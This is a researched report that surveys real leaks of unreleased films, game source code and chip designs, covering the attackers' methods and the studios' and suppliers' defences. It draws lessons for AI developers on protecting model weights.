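The Board asked how companies could expect to withstand rich criminal syndicates and states if a loose group that included juveniles could breach them so easily. It implied that they couldn't, which is hard to dispute for the companies that Lapsus$ breached in 2022. A state's hackers can also buy passwords and call help desks, and they have methods that Lapsus$ did not use, such as exploiting software flaws that the maker doesn't know about.

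It is harder to draw conclusions about a particular AI developer in 2026, because Lapsus$ could attack many companies and move on from those that resisted. If a group has a 10% chance of getting into any one company and tries 20, it has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. A thief who wants the weights of a leading closed model has only a handful of targets, and with five the chance falls to 41%. The Board noted that some of Lapsus$'s attempts failed but did not count them, so the group's real success rate is unknown.

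Weights can also be made harder to reach than source code. Engineers have to read code to work on it, so one ordinary account can expose a lot of it. Lapsus$ apparently took code for hundreds of Microsoft projects through a single account that Microsoft said had limited access. If an AI developer follows RAND's advice and lets most staff use the weights without being able to copy them, a thief with an engineer's login could not copy them either.

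Lapsus$ rarely stopped at the first account it broke into, and looked for administrators' accounts. If an administrator can switch off the restriction on copying weights, so can an attacker who takes over that administrator's account. A developer that has not reached RAND's SL3 should not count on keeping out even a group like Lapsus$.

A developer can partly check this by hiring testers to try the same tricks on its help desk and administrators. One company told the Board that it already trained its agents with real attempts to deceive them by phone. If the testers get near the weights, the developer should not expect an upload limit or encryption scheme alone to fix the problem. If they fail, the developer has some evidence that it could resist Lapsus$, but much less that it could resist a state.

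## Why do films and television episodes leak before release?

A studio cannot finish or sell a film without giving copies to other companies, and a thief needs only one of those copies. Outside firms add visual effects, mix the sound, dub and subtitle the dialogue, cut trailers and manufacture discs. Critics and awards voters also see the film before the public does. Several leaks have come through suppliers, although the hackers who leaked Sony's films in 2014 broke into the studio's own network.

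| Who needs a copy | What they need | A leak of that kind of copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editors and effects firms | Unfinished scenes or a rough version | *X-Men Origins: Wolverine*, 2009 |
| Sound studios | Whole episodes, though not at full picture quality | *Orange Is the New Black*, 2017 |
| Dubbing and subtitling firms | Whole episodes, sometimes a year early | Several Netflix titles, 2024 |
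| Marketing and events staff | Clips, or an episode for a preview | An anime episode marked "Japan Expo 2024" |
| Disc manufacturers | The finished film at full quality | *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, 2022 |
| Critics and awards voters | The finished film, to watch at home | *The Revenant* |
| The broadcaster or streaming service | Everything | *Mutiny*, 2026 |

### Unfinished films

Editors and effects artists work from workprints, rough versions of a film that may lack some effects, music or sound. In March 2009, about a month before *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* reached cinemas, Gilberto Sanchez uploaded a nearly final workprint to the file-hosting site Megaupload and posted links to it on two public websites. The studio, Fox, got the file removed within about a day, but by then it had spread "like wildfire", according to prosecutors quoted in the Justice Department's *New York Man Sentenced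 to One Year in Federal Prison* (2011). ComicBook.com's *Pirate Who Leaked X-MEN ORIGINS* reports over 4 million downloads before the release.

Sanchez went to prison for a year, but he doesn't seem to have taken the film from the people making it. According to CBR, he said he bought the disc for $5 on a street corner near his home in the Bronx. Nobody has publicly identified the original source, so the case is good evidence of how fast a film spreads but not of which company it leaked from.

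The origin of a more recent leak is just as unclear. In August 2026, four and a half minutes of unfinished footage from *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* appeared online, ten months before the film was due in cinemas. The Pulse of NH's *Christopher Miller slams ‘Spider-Man* (2026) does not identify where the footage came from.

### Sound and dubbing studios

The best-documented theft from a supplier happened at Larson Studios, a family business in Hollywood that finished the sound for television programmes. The hackers, an extortion group called the Dark Overlord, apparently found Larson by accident. According to CIO Dive, the FBI established that the group had been searching the internet for computers running old versions of Windows. Larson's computer ran Windows 7, according to a press report copied to the BreachExchange mailing list. Microsoft was still issuing security fixes for Windows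 7, but it is unclear whether Larson had installed them.

Two days before Christmas 2016, Larson's owners received text messages telling them to check their email. On Christmas Day the company's director of digital systems found that someone had deleted data from its server, and Larson called the FBI. The hackers threatened to release the new season of Netflix's *Orange Is the New Black*. Larson eventually paid them more than $50,000.

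Larson did not tell its clients at first because the hackers had warned it not to. The clients found out when the hackers began demanding separate ransoms from them (Fortune, June 2017). Netflix refused to pay. In April the group released one episode and then the rest of what it had, more than a month before the season was due. TheWrap's *Dark Overlord Hackers* describes this as the entire season, but an earlier Fortune report (2017) counted the first 10 of 13 episodes.

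The hackers said they were punishing Larson for talking to the FBI. That may be true, but Larson had first called the FBI on Christmas Day, apparently before it paid, and the group also had a reason to make an example of Netflix. Whatever the motive, Larson had paid only for a promise to delete the episodes, and it had no way to check that the hackers hadn't kept a copy.

Netflix lost more episodes through a supplier in 2024. Iyuno, a company that dubs and subtitles programmes, confirmed on 9 August that there had been "unauthorized access to confidential content". Clips and complete unreleased episodes had appeared online, according to Cluley's *Hacker leaks upcoming episodes of Netflix shows online following security breach* (2024). BGR reported that the titles included the second season of *Arcane*, the third season of *Heartstopper* and the film *Spellbound*. The thieves may also have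 had the fifth season of *Stranger Things*. Trend Micro's *Monthly Data Breach Alert* (2024) lists it among the affected shows, but heise online's *Data leak* treats its inclusion as a rumour.

Dubbing firms need their copies early so that a series can come out in many languages on the same day. Travis Doering, commenting on the breach for What's on Netflix's *Netflix “Aggressively Taking Action” Against Leaks As Source Is Revealed*, said that Iyuno held workprints "sometimes a year in advance". A thief who breaks into such a firm can therefore find several studios' unreleased work in one place, long before it is due out.

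### Discs and screeners

A disc factory receives the finished film at full quality. Steven Hale, who worked for a disc manufacturer and distributor in Memphis, stole hundreds of discs there between about February 2021 and March 2022 and sold them online. The authorities later seized about 1,160 discs from him. Someone bypassed the encryption on one stolen disc, a Blu-ray of *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, and the film was online more than a month before the disc went on sale. The film had already been in cinemas, but pirates hadn't had a copy of that quality before. People downloaded the leaked copy tens of millions of times, according to the Justice Department's *Employee at Multinational DVD Company Sentenced to Over Four Years Prison*.

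Hale received 57 months in prison in 2025, much of it for possessing a gun as a convicted felon. His sentence for copyright infringement was 21 months, to run at the same time, according to TorrentFreak's *Employee Who Leaked ‘Spider-Man’ Blu-ray Sentenced to Nearly 5 Years Prison*. Hale needed no hacking skills because his job gave him access to the discs.

Studios also send screeners to critics and awards voters. ComicBookMovie.com's *Paramount Is Now Investigating How Avatar, Legend of Aang* lists *The Revenant*, *Zero Dark Thirty* and *Game of Thrones* among the titles whose screeners leaked days or weeks early. When screeners came on disc, anyone who handled the post or visited a voter's home could copy one, so a screener could leak even if the voter was honest.

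Studios have largely replaced these discs with streaming. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, banned disc screeners starting with the 2022 ceremony. With streaming, no disc can get lost in the post, and the studio can cut off a viewer's access at any time. But the company that runs the streaming service holds many films on servers that hackers anywhere can try to reach.

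Hackers may have stolen a film from an outside company in 2026. In April, the animated film *The Legend of Aang: The Last Airbender* leaked in full, six months before its planned release on the streaming service Paramount+. Paramount ruled out its own systems as the source and began looking at outside companies that had access to the film. One was Vision Media, which runs awards screenings for Paramount, Disney, Netflix and NBCUniversal. A hacker had reported flaws in Vision Media's network. In a recorded call on 22 April, the company's chief executive told the hacker that intruders "seem to have access to content" on its servers and that he didn't know how. Bleeding Cool's *Avatar*, which relays this from The Hollywood Reporter, stresses that nobody had officially found Vision Media at fault.

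Accounts of who leaked the film conflict. A user on X who posted clips said someone had accidentally emailed them the film. Singapore police arrested a 26-year-old man who they said had remotely got into a media server, downloaded an unreleased animated film and posted parts of it. The Singapore Police Force's *Man Arrested For Unauthorised Access To A Media-Content Server* (2026) does not name the film or the server's owner, but TheWrap's *‘The Legend of Aang* identifies the film as *Aang*. Other reports said that several people had been sharing it and that the person who posted it was not the hacker. The arrested man may have been only one of the people who had a copy.

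### Leaks from the studio's own systems

Studios can also lose material directly from their own systems. In July 2017 hackers broke into HBO, the American television network that made *Game of Thrones*. Better control of suppliers would have done little to prevent this. Executives told staff that they did not believe the intruders had compromised the email system "as a whole". *Hackers Leak ‘Game Of Thrones’ Documents and HBO Emails* (Meyer, 2017) reported that the hackers published some HBO emails and documents about the series in early August.

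Some films leak by accident, without any theft. In August 2026, days before the action film *Mutiny* was due in cinemas, the whole film was available on Amazon's Prime Video for at least several hours. Franklin (2026) reported in *Film Buyers Fuming Over "Mutiny" Leak* that this seemed to be a mistake involving the film's product page. A release system must be able to send a film to millions of people, so one wrong setting can do as much damage as a break-in.

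### Giving suppliers less to steal

The simplest defence is to give each supplier only what its work requires. A sound editor needs to see when a door closes but doesn't need cinema picture quality. A dubbing actor may need to see only the speaker's mouth, so some studios black out the rest of the picture. Studios also put visible watermarks, such as the recipient's name or "property of" the studio, across working copies. These make the copy unpleasant to watch and remind the recipient that a leak could be traced to them.

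Precautions reduced the harm from the Iyuno leak but did not prevent the theft. Trend Micro described low-resolution footage with visible watermarks, and heise online noted that many of the episodes looked unfinished. The thieves could spoil the plots, but people who wanted to watch the shows properly still had a reason to wait for Netflix.

Studios cannot use poor-quality or watermarked copies at every stage. The people who correct a film's colours need the best picture available, and a disc factory needs exactly what customers will buy. In the *Aang* case, the X user allegedly posted a full copy without a watermark, according to GamesRadar+'s *Avatar Aang*. Either an unmarked copy had leaked or someone had removed the watermark. Giving a dubbing studio poor-quality copies does not protect a film if a thief can get a good copy elsewhere.

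### Marking each copy

A hidden watermark changes the picture too slightly for viewers to notice, for instance by making small areas a little brighter. Software given the pattern can recover an identifying number from a leaked copy, often even after compression. No Film School's *'The Legend of Aang'* advises filmmakers to mark each recipient's copy differently and to encrypt files when sending them. Encryption protects a file in transit, but the recipient still has to decrypt it to work on it.

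One common way to trace a leaked copy of a streamed film is to prepare two versions of every short segment, A and B, which look the same but carry different hidden marks. The server sends each viewer a different sequence of As and Bs. Twenty segments allow 2^20, or more than a million, different sequences, so if each segment lasts six seconds, two minutes of leaked video could be enough to identify one viewer in a million. Real systems need more video than that, because compression and editing make some of the marks unreadable.

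Two viewers can also defeat the marks by comparing their copies, finding the segments that differ and mixing them into a sequence that belongs to neither viewer. Designers can choose sequences that still expose a small group of viewers who work together, but the leaked clip then has to be much longer to identify them.

Even a perfectly readable watermark shows only which copy leaked, not who took it. If hackers steal a film from a dubbing studio, the watermark will lead investigators to the studio rather than to the hackers. One anime episode that leaked in August 2024 reportedly carried the words "Japan Expo 2024", the name of a convention held that July. Techworm (2024) took this to mean that someone had obtained the episode at the event. But the same article links that summer's leaks to Iyuno, and a copy made for a convention could also have leaked from a company that worked on it beforehand.

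Mass-produced discs are harder still to trace. A factory presses thousands of them from the same master, so any watermark is identical on every disc. A watermark could have shown that the leaked *Spider-Man* came from a retail Blu-ray, but not who had taken the disc. The case against Hale began with a referral from the film industry's anti-piracy alliance, according to Piracy Monitor's *Former employee at Memphis replication facility sentenced for pre-release DVD piracy*. The source of the leak did not become public until his indictment in February 2025, about three years after the film appeared online.

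### Auditing suppliers

In 2018, the year after the Larson leak, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, helped set up the Trusted Partner Network to assess suppliers' security. Studios had been inspecting suppliers separately, so one small company could face several overlapping audits. Under the programme, a supplier reports how far it follows the association's security guidelines, and an approved outside assessor can check its answers. Each studio decides for itself whether to use that supplier.

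An assessor might well have noticed Larson's old Windows computer, but an assessment describes a company on a particular date, and the Dark Overlord was scanning the internet for new targets. A studio that depends on small suppliers could cheaply run similar scans every day and tell a supplier when it finds an exposed machine. This would address the way the hackers found Larson, but it would not stop an employee like Hale from carrying discs out of a factory.

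After the *Aang* leak, Deeds Magazine's *When the Vault Breaks Open* blamed "lax vendor oversight" and an industry that treats security as a cost. This is plausible, but investigators had not established which company lost the film or whether a better audit would have found the weakness.

### Have these defences reduced leaks?

There is little public evidence on whether the defences work. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy, called leaks as prominent as the *Spider-Man* one "rare", but that could be because the defences work or because few suppliers' employees want to leak films. Studios do not publish how many copies they send out or how many attempted thefts fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a leak rate. There also seems to be no public comparison of suppliers that passed through the Trusted Partner Network with those that did not.

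A fall in screener leaks would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect weaker demand as much as stronger security. Films now reach home streaming sooner after their cinema release than they did when awards voters received discs, and pirates can then copy them in excellent quality. A screener leaked two weeks before the streaming release is worth less to a pirate than one leaked three months before.

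The narrower claim, that poor working copies limit the harm, has the strongest evidence, because the Iyuno footage was marked and of low quality. Replacing discs with streamed screeners almost certainly prevents disc theft. Whether it reduces leaks overall depends on how well companies like Vision Media protect their servers, and the 2026 case is a reason for doubt.

### What a watermark achieves once a copy is out

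Tracing a leak does not undo it. Fox removed the *Wolverine* workprint within about a day, and Singapore's police arrested their suspect within a day of receiving a report, but in both cases other people already had copies. Paramount brought the release of *Aang* forward from October to July.

Companies that sell anti-piracy technology make a similar distinction. In *Why streaming antipiracy needs to move from reactive to preventive* (Scardilli, 2026), Maria Malinkowitsch of Verimatrix, one such company, contrasts measures that locate a leak afterwards with measures that stop illegal streams while they are running, or at least cut the number of pirates to "a chasable amount". Cutting off even some illegal streams helps protect a live football match, which loses most of its value when it ends, but it helps much less with an unreleased film, because a single pirate can supply everyone else.

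A watermark can still prevent a leak by deterring the person who would have caused it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that someone with legitimate access leaks a film and an independent 10% chance that a hacker steals and leaks it. The chance of at least one leak is 19%. If watermarks deter half of the leaks by people with legitimate access and none by hackers, that chance falls only to 14.5%. Watermarks can deter only people who expect investigators to trace the copy to them, and the watermark on a copy stolen from a supplier identifies the supplier, not the hacker.

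Watermarks are more useful for protecting the next film. A studio that learns which supplier lost an episode can stop sending it new ones until the supplier has fixed its security, which matters a great deal to a company that releases something every week. An AI developer could similarly make tiny changes to each copy of a model's weights, so that a stolen copy would show which server it came from. The developer would first have to obtain the stolen copy. Film pirates usually post theirs publicly, but a state would have good reason to keep stolen weights to itself. By contrast, the developer can check a log of who opened the file without finding the stolen copy.

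## How have game studios lost source code and unfinished games?

A film studio can send a dubbing firm a low-quality copy of one episode, but people who make games usually need far more of the product. An artist who redesigns a car has to see it moving in the game, and a programmer who changes how cars steer may break code that someone else wrote. Studios therefore keep the unfinished game on shared servers, and hundreds of staff and outside contractors copy files from them every day. Hackers have stolen from such servers since at least 2003.

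### What a studio holds

An unfinished game consists of source code, art and sound files, and builds, which are runnable versions the studio makes from the code and files. Part of the code is usually an engine, which draws the graphics and simulates movement. A studio may use one engine for many games, so a single theft can expose how all of them work.

Source code takes up little space because it is text. Ten million lines at 40 characters each come to 400 MB, which would fit on a CD. Art and sound make up most of a game project's data, which often reaches hundreds of gigabytes, or more if the repository keeps old versions. A programmer who joins the project may copy much of that data to a new computer on the first day and then download the changes each morning. On a network monitor, that first download could look much like a theft.

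Contractors often don't need all of a game's files. A firm that models buildings may need only some of the art, and testers need only a build. But a build is a playable copy of the game, so if it leaks, anyone with the right machine can play it.

| Studio and date of theft | What leaked | Volume | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valve, 2003 | *Half-Life 2* code and a build | No reliable figure | The code appeared online |
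| Nintendo, probably 2018 | Code and early versions of old games | No confirmed total | Files appeared online in 2020 |
| Capcom, 2020 | Business files and release plans | 1 TB claimed | The thieves locked its computers |
| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | Code for several games | 364 GB reportedly published | The thieves locked its computers |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | *FIFA 21* and engine code | 780 GB claimed, about 750 GB published | The thieves advertised it for sale |
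| Rockstar, 2022 | Footage of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, some code | About 90 clips published | The thief announced it |
| Insomniac, 2023 | A build of *Wolverine*, staff records | 1.67 TB published | The thieves announced it |
| Game Freak, 2024 | *Pokémon* code and design papers | About 1 TB claimed | Files appeared online |

### Intruders at Valve, Nintendo and Game Freak

Axel Gembe, a young German, broke into the American studio Valve while it was making *Half-Life 2*. He later said he had found an account named "build" with no password. In October 2003, Valve's head, Gabe Newell, told fans that someone had started reading his email around 11 September. Newell said his computer then began to malfunction, so he wiped it and reinstalled the software, but around 19 September someone copied the game's source code.

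Valve also found keystroke-recording programs on several employees' computers. Newell suspected that the intruder had installed them through a flaw in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Gembe may have used both routes. Valve had noticed a symptom days before the theft but treated it as a fault in one computer.

Gembe said he had shared the code with someone else, who published it. In 2004 he wrote to Newell and asked for a job. Valve interviewed him by telephone and worked with the FBI on a plan to bring him to the United States, but German police arrested him first. A German court gave him two years' probation.

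In July 2020, anonymous users of the message board 4chan posted a large collection of Nintendo's internal material, some of it from the early 1990s. Nintendo has not explained how the material leaked. Many people suspect it came from a 2018 intrusion by Zammis Clark, a British security researcher. A London court heard that Clark had reached Nintendo's game development servers in March 2018 and copied 2,365 usernames and passwords before the company noticed in May. If the files came from that intrusion, someone kept them private for about two years.

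Game Freak, the Japanese studio behind the *Pokémon* games, admitted in October 2024 that an intruder had broken into its servers that August. It confirmed losing 2,606 records containing names and work email addresses. It did not confirm the source code and design papers that appeared online at about the same time, which the people circulating them said totalled 1 TB. More *Pokémon* material appeared in October 2025, possibly from the same theft.

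### Ransomware gangs

Other thieves copied a studio's files and then locked its computers with ransomware. *EA game source code stolen in hack*, a 2021 note by the law firm Clyde & Co, mentions Capcom and CD Projekt Red as recent victims.

Capcom, the Japanese maker of *Resident Evil*, is unusual because it published an explanation of how its attackers got in. They used an old VPN device that its American subsidiary had kept connected to the network as a backup during the pandemic, even though Capcom had newer equipment.

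CD Projekt Red, the Polish studio behind *Cyberpunk 2077*, discovered in February 2021 that thieves had stolen its source code, and it published their ransom note. It could restore its computers from backups and refused to pay, but the thieves still had copies of the code. They put it up for auction within days, and in June the company confirmed that people were circulating its data.

On 12 December 2023, the extortion group Rhysida announced that it had stolen data from Insomniac Games, a Californian studio owned by Sony. It asked for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $2 million, and gave the studio a week to respond. On 19 December it published more than 1.3 million files, including scans of employees' passports. Rhysida said this was 98% of what it had taken, which would put the total at about 1.7 TB. It also claimed to have taken over an administrator's account within 25 minutes of breaking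 in. Neither Insomniac nor CD Projekt Red has publicly explained how its attackers first got in.

### A $10 cookie at Electronic Arts

The clearest account of a break-in at a game company comes from the group that stole from Electronic Arts (EA). In June 2021 a representative of the group described the theft to Vice and shared screenshots, and EA confirmed the broad outline.

The hackers paid $10 for stolen cookies, the browser files that hold access tokens. They used one to get into EA's Slack, where they told IT support that they had lost their phone at a party and asked for the second proof of identity they needed to enter the company's network. They said this worked twice.

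Inside the network, the hackers found a service that developers used to compile games (turn source code into a runnable program). They created a virtual machine on it, a simulated computer that gave them a better view of the network. They then got into another service and downloaded the code.

According to *EA just suffered a major hack* (Vanian, 2021), EA's engine, Frostbite, also ran *Battlefield* and *Madden NFL 21*. EA said it lost a "limited amount" of source code and tools. The 780 GB the hackers claimed would be hard to call limited if it was all code, but most of it may have been other material. The hackers published a compressed archive of about 750 GB in July after EA didn't pay, so their figure seems to have been roughly right.

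A stranger used EA's chat program to contact IT support while posing as a colleague. Support staff may have trusted the message because it came from inside the company, even if they would have been suspicious of a phone call from an unknown number.

### Grand Theft Auto VI

Arion Kurtaj was the older of the two teenagers whom a London jury linked to Lapsus$ in 2023. In September 2022, he broke into Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, while on bail for hacking Nvidia and the British phone companies BT and EE (AOL, *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order*). Police had put him in a Travelodge hotel in Bicester, near Oxford, to protect him from rival hackers who had threatened him over his stolen Bitcoin (TechSpot, *Lapsus$ hacker pleads guilty to breaching Rockstar and leaking GTA 6 footage*, 2026). They had also confiscated his laptop and banned him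 from using the internet (Communications of the ACM, *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*).

Kurtaj plugged an Amazon Fire Stick into the hotel television and connected a keyboard and mouse. He also had a mobile phone. A Fire Stick is a small computer made for streaming video, and it can go online. The jury heard that Kurtaj used it to reach cloud computing services, which rent out computers in data centres. If he did the copying on a rented computer, the files could have gone straight from Rockstar to a data centre, so the hotel's Wi-Fi would not have slowed it down.

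It is less clear how he first got into Rockstar's systems. TechSpot reports that he deceived people to get into Uber, Revolut and BT/EE, but not that he did so at Rockstar. He probably used a stolen or borrowed login, since Lapsus$ usually got in that way. If so, Rockstar could have stopped him by refusing connections from any computer it had not issued, though this would not stop a hacker who had taken over an employee's work laptop.

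Kurtaj announced himself on Rockstar's Slack and threatened to start releasing the source code if the company did not contact him on Telegram within 24 hours. Rockstar did not reply. Late on Saturday 17 September, he posted a folder of 90 video clips, with nearly an hour of footage in total, on GTAForums, a site for fans of the series, under the name "teapotuberhacker".

People familiar with the game's development told Fortune (2022) that the leak was real, though some had doubted it because of its scale. On Monday Rockstar confirmed that an intruder had downloaded confidential information from its systems (Francis, 2022). GTAForums removed the videos at Rockstar's request, according to Silicon Republic's *Rockstar Games confirms Grand Theft Auto 6 leaks after hack* (2022), but they were already circulating elsewhere.

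Reports differ on how much source code came out with the clips. Digital Trends' *Rockstar says Grand Theft Auto 6 leaks won’t have ‘long-term’ effects* (2022) says the first post also contained code from *Grand Theft Auto V*, and TechSpot says Kurtaj posted source code as well as clips. Only samples seem to have circulated at the time. A much fuller copy of the code for *Grand Theft Auto V* appeared on Christmas Eve 2023, when Kurtaj was already in custody. Other people apparently had the files by then, so detaining him did not contain the leak.

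#### What it cost

According to GamesRadar, which cites the BBC, Rockstar said the breach cost it $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time. The $5 million may or may not include the staff time. It is about an eighth of the direct costs that Sony Pictures reported, but Sony's attackers also wiped its computers, which Kurtaj did not do to Rockstar's.

Kurtaj's lawyers argued that the success of the game's trailer showed he had done no serious harm, according to Engadget's *Teen GTA 6 hacker sentenced to an indefinite hospitalization*. Rockstar had said in 2022 that it expected no effect on its schedule. Both points concern the game's prospects, while the $5 million was apparently the cost of dealing with the intrusion. A company can spend a lot of money investigating a theft that barely reduces its sales. The leak also revealed that one of the playable characters is a woman, a surprise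 Rockstar had been saving for its marketing.

#### What the courts decided

Psychiatrists judged Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to stand trial in 2023. The jury therefore decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged, not whether he had criminal intent. It found that he had committed 12 offences, according to The Star's *Jury says UK teens were part of the hacking group* (2023). City of London Police listed six charges of computer misuse, three of blackmail, two of fraud and one of failing to comply with a section 49 notice, an order to hand over a password or encryption key. That December a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

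A routine assessment in late 2025 found him fit for trial, and he moved to prison in January 2026. On 16 November, three days before the scheduled release of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, he pleaded guilty to every count. The plea replaced a jury's earlier finding about his actions with a criminal conviction.

A week later he received a seven-year sentence but walked free from Woolwich Crown Court the same day because he had already served enough of it in custody, according to IBTimes UK's *Gta 6 Hacker Arion Kurtaj Walks Free Despite Seven-Year Jail Sentence* (2026). A five-year court order restricts his online activity, including his use of Telegram and Discord, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Hakeri shqiptar i GTA 6, dënohet me 7 vite burg*. Such orders are hard to enforce. Kurtaj broke an internet ban in 2022 while living in a hotel chosen by the police, and he later got a mobile phone in prison.

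### Further leaks at Rockstar in 2026

In April 2026, in the months before the game came out, the extortion group ShinyHunters obtained more of Rockstar's data and demanded a ransom. *A Hacker Who Attacked GTA 6 Dev Rockstar Games Has Been Caught* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Rockstar did not pay and that the leak did little damage. Dutch police later arrested a 24-year-old man in Amsterdam whom they described as a member of the group.

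Worse leaks began on 18 August, when someone using the name Cyberleek started releasing gameplay clips and what looked like the game's full map, a little each day. According to GRYOnline.pl's *Wycieki GTA 6 budzą frustrację pracowników Rockstara*, Cyberleek demanded hundreds of thousands of dollars. It isn't clear how the leaker obtained the material.

Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, had not said whether the clips were genuine. On 20 August it asked a New York court for permission to demand user data from Microsoft and Discord. The Brussels Times' *Publisher of world's most anticipated game 'GTA VI' goes after leaks* (2026) points out that this request effectively confirmed the clips were genuine. Take-Two had to claim the stolen material as its own to get the court's help. By 24 August a notice had replaced Cyberleek's website, but Parreno (2026), in *Cyberleek Down*, found that the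 leaker was already setting up copies of the site.

A separate leak that week came from a file that few people would think to guard, a recording of what an Xbox console's processors were doing at a given moment. Developers usually make these recordings to find out why a picture looks wrong or loads slowly. *Another GTA 6 Data Leak Has Occurred, Separate From Cyberleek* (Parreno, 2026) reports that this one contained character models and details of the map. Nobody could play it, and one member of the fan community dismissed it as mostly useless, but it shows how routine work creates copies of a secret outside the repository. AI developers have a similar problem, because they save copies of a model's weights throughout training and may forget where some of them are.

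### How the thieves got in

Only EA and Capcom have publicly confirmed how their thieves got in. EA's thieves used a stolen login session and unwitting help from an employee. Capcom's thieves attacked an old network device, probably through a software flaw, though Capcom did not confirm the flaw. Valve's thief said he got in through an account without a password, while Valve suspected a software flaw. Rockstar's thief probably used someone's login.

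Thieves got in through ordinary accounts and work tools in one of the eight thefts, and probably in two more. A software flaw probably explains one theft and may have contributed to another. The other four are unexplained, so it is unclear which route is more common. Companies may be more willing to admit to a clever attack than to an employee's mistake, so staff could easily have been deceived in some of the unexplained cases too.

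What happened after the first login is clearer. EA's thieves used a developers' service, and Kurtaj used his target's internal chat. They didn't need special software to find valuable files, because studios set up these systems to help newcomers find files quickly.

### Did any studio stop the copying?

None of the eight studios is known to have stopped a theft partway through. Nintendo found its 2018 intruder after about two months. Capcom and CD Projekt Red learned of their thefts when their computers stopped working, and Rockstar had received Kurtaj's message by the time he began posting. Extortionists have little reason to announce a theft before they finish copying.

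The French publisher Ubisoft is the best candidate for a partial success. In December 2023 the malware researchers vx-underground relayed a hacker's claim to have been inside its systems for about 48 hours. The hacker said they had hoped to take about 900 GB but lost access first. Ubisoft confirmed only that it was investigating.

Even if the story is true, Ubisoft may have been lucky. Copying 900 GB in 48 hours takes an average of 42 megabits per second, and a rented server with a 1-gigabit connection could copy that much in two hours. The hacker probably spent much of the time looking around. Someone who already knew where the files were could have finished long before Ubisoft noticed.

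## How do chip designs and hardware files get out?

Game studios have mostly lost files from their own servers. Chip and computer companies face that risk too, but they also have to share files with other firms, because few make a finished product alone. The company that designs a chip often pays a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) to manufacture it. The foundry buys its machines from equipment makers, and another company may assemble the laptop the chip goes into.

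| File | What it contains | Who else may hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | The circuits, and the shapes to print on each layer of the chip | The foundry and the firms that make its printing masks |
| Manufacturing recipe | The order of the steps, with the machine and settings for each | Equipment makers, usually only for steps their machines perform |
| Product drawings | How the parts of a computer fit together and connect | Assemblers and parts suppliers |
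| Firmware | Software built into hardware, such as the program that starts a computer | Firmware specialists and computer makers |
| Signing key | A secret number used to prove that firmware is genuine | Ideally nobody |

The full layout of a modern chip can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a process recipe is mostly text and numbers, and a signing key fits on a sheet of paper.

### Two years inside NXP

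NXP is a Dutch company whose chips go into cars, passports and bank cards. In November 2023 the newspaper NRC reported that hackers had been in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. Researchers call the group Chimera and link it to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor.

The hackers started with login details from earlier data leaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. SC Magazine adds that they guessed passwords by brute force and changed the phone numbers on accounts to get around the second login check. They then looked for the protected servers that held chip designs. According to NRC, they packed files into encrypted archives, sent these out through ordinary cloud storage services, and returned every few weeks to look for anything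 new.

NXP found out about the intrusion because the same group broke into the reservation system of Transavia, a KLM subsidiary, in September 2019. Computable reported that Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, noticed connections between the hackers and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. Seven Taiwanese chip companies were also affected, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*.

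Van Gerven reports in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that the hackers took "large amounts" of sensitive data, but it is unclear which designs and software these included. There is no public figure for the volume. Over two years, even a large theft could have been slow. Copying 1 TB in that time would mean sending only about 1.4 GB a day, roughly half an hour of high-definition video.

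NXP mentioned the breach in its annual reports and said it expected no material effect on its business. It told the press that it had made no separate announcement because there was little risk of anyone using the data to copy its products. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a chip design is normally tied to one factory's process. But someone could still study the design of a passport or bank-card chip for security flaws without making one.

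### Photographs of TSMC's screens

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, lost documents about its 2-nanometre process to people working for one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before moving to a marketing job at the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From mid-2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and asked them to log in to TSMC's database remotely. They photographed the screen with a phone and obtained more than ten confidential documents, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026).

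Chen wanted to help his employer, Tokyo Electron, win equipment orders for the 2-nanometre process, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. A few documents about what the customer needed could be enough for a supplier preparing a bid, even if it could not make the chips itself.

TSMC's monitoring system flagged suspicious patterns of access in July 2025, according to the website Parameter. If that is right, the system reacted to how people were opening files rather than to how much data was leaving, and it did so about two years after the meetings began. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that Taiwanese prosecutors had arrested six people and that Tokyo Electron had dismissed an employee.

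In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under the National Security Act and other laws. Three TSMC engineers received six, three and two years. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen and the engineer sentenced to six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Another Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

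The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended for three years. The company said no confidential data had leaked, according to *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (Chen, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the convictions, unless the company meant that nothing had gone beyond its own staff.

TSMC kept the supplier. In June 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the two companies still worked well together, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). Few companies make the kind of machines this supplier sells, so a foundry cannot drop it as easily as a film studio can drop a dubbing firm.

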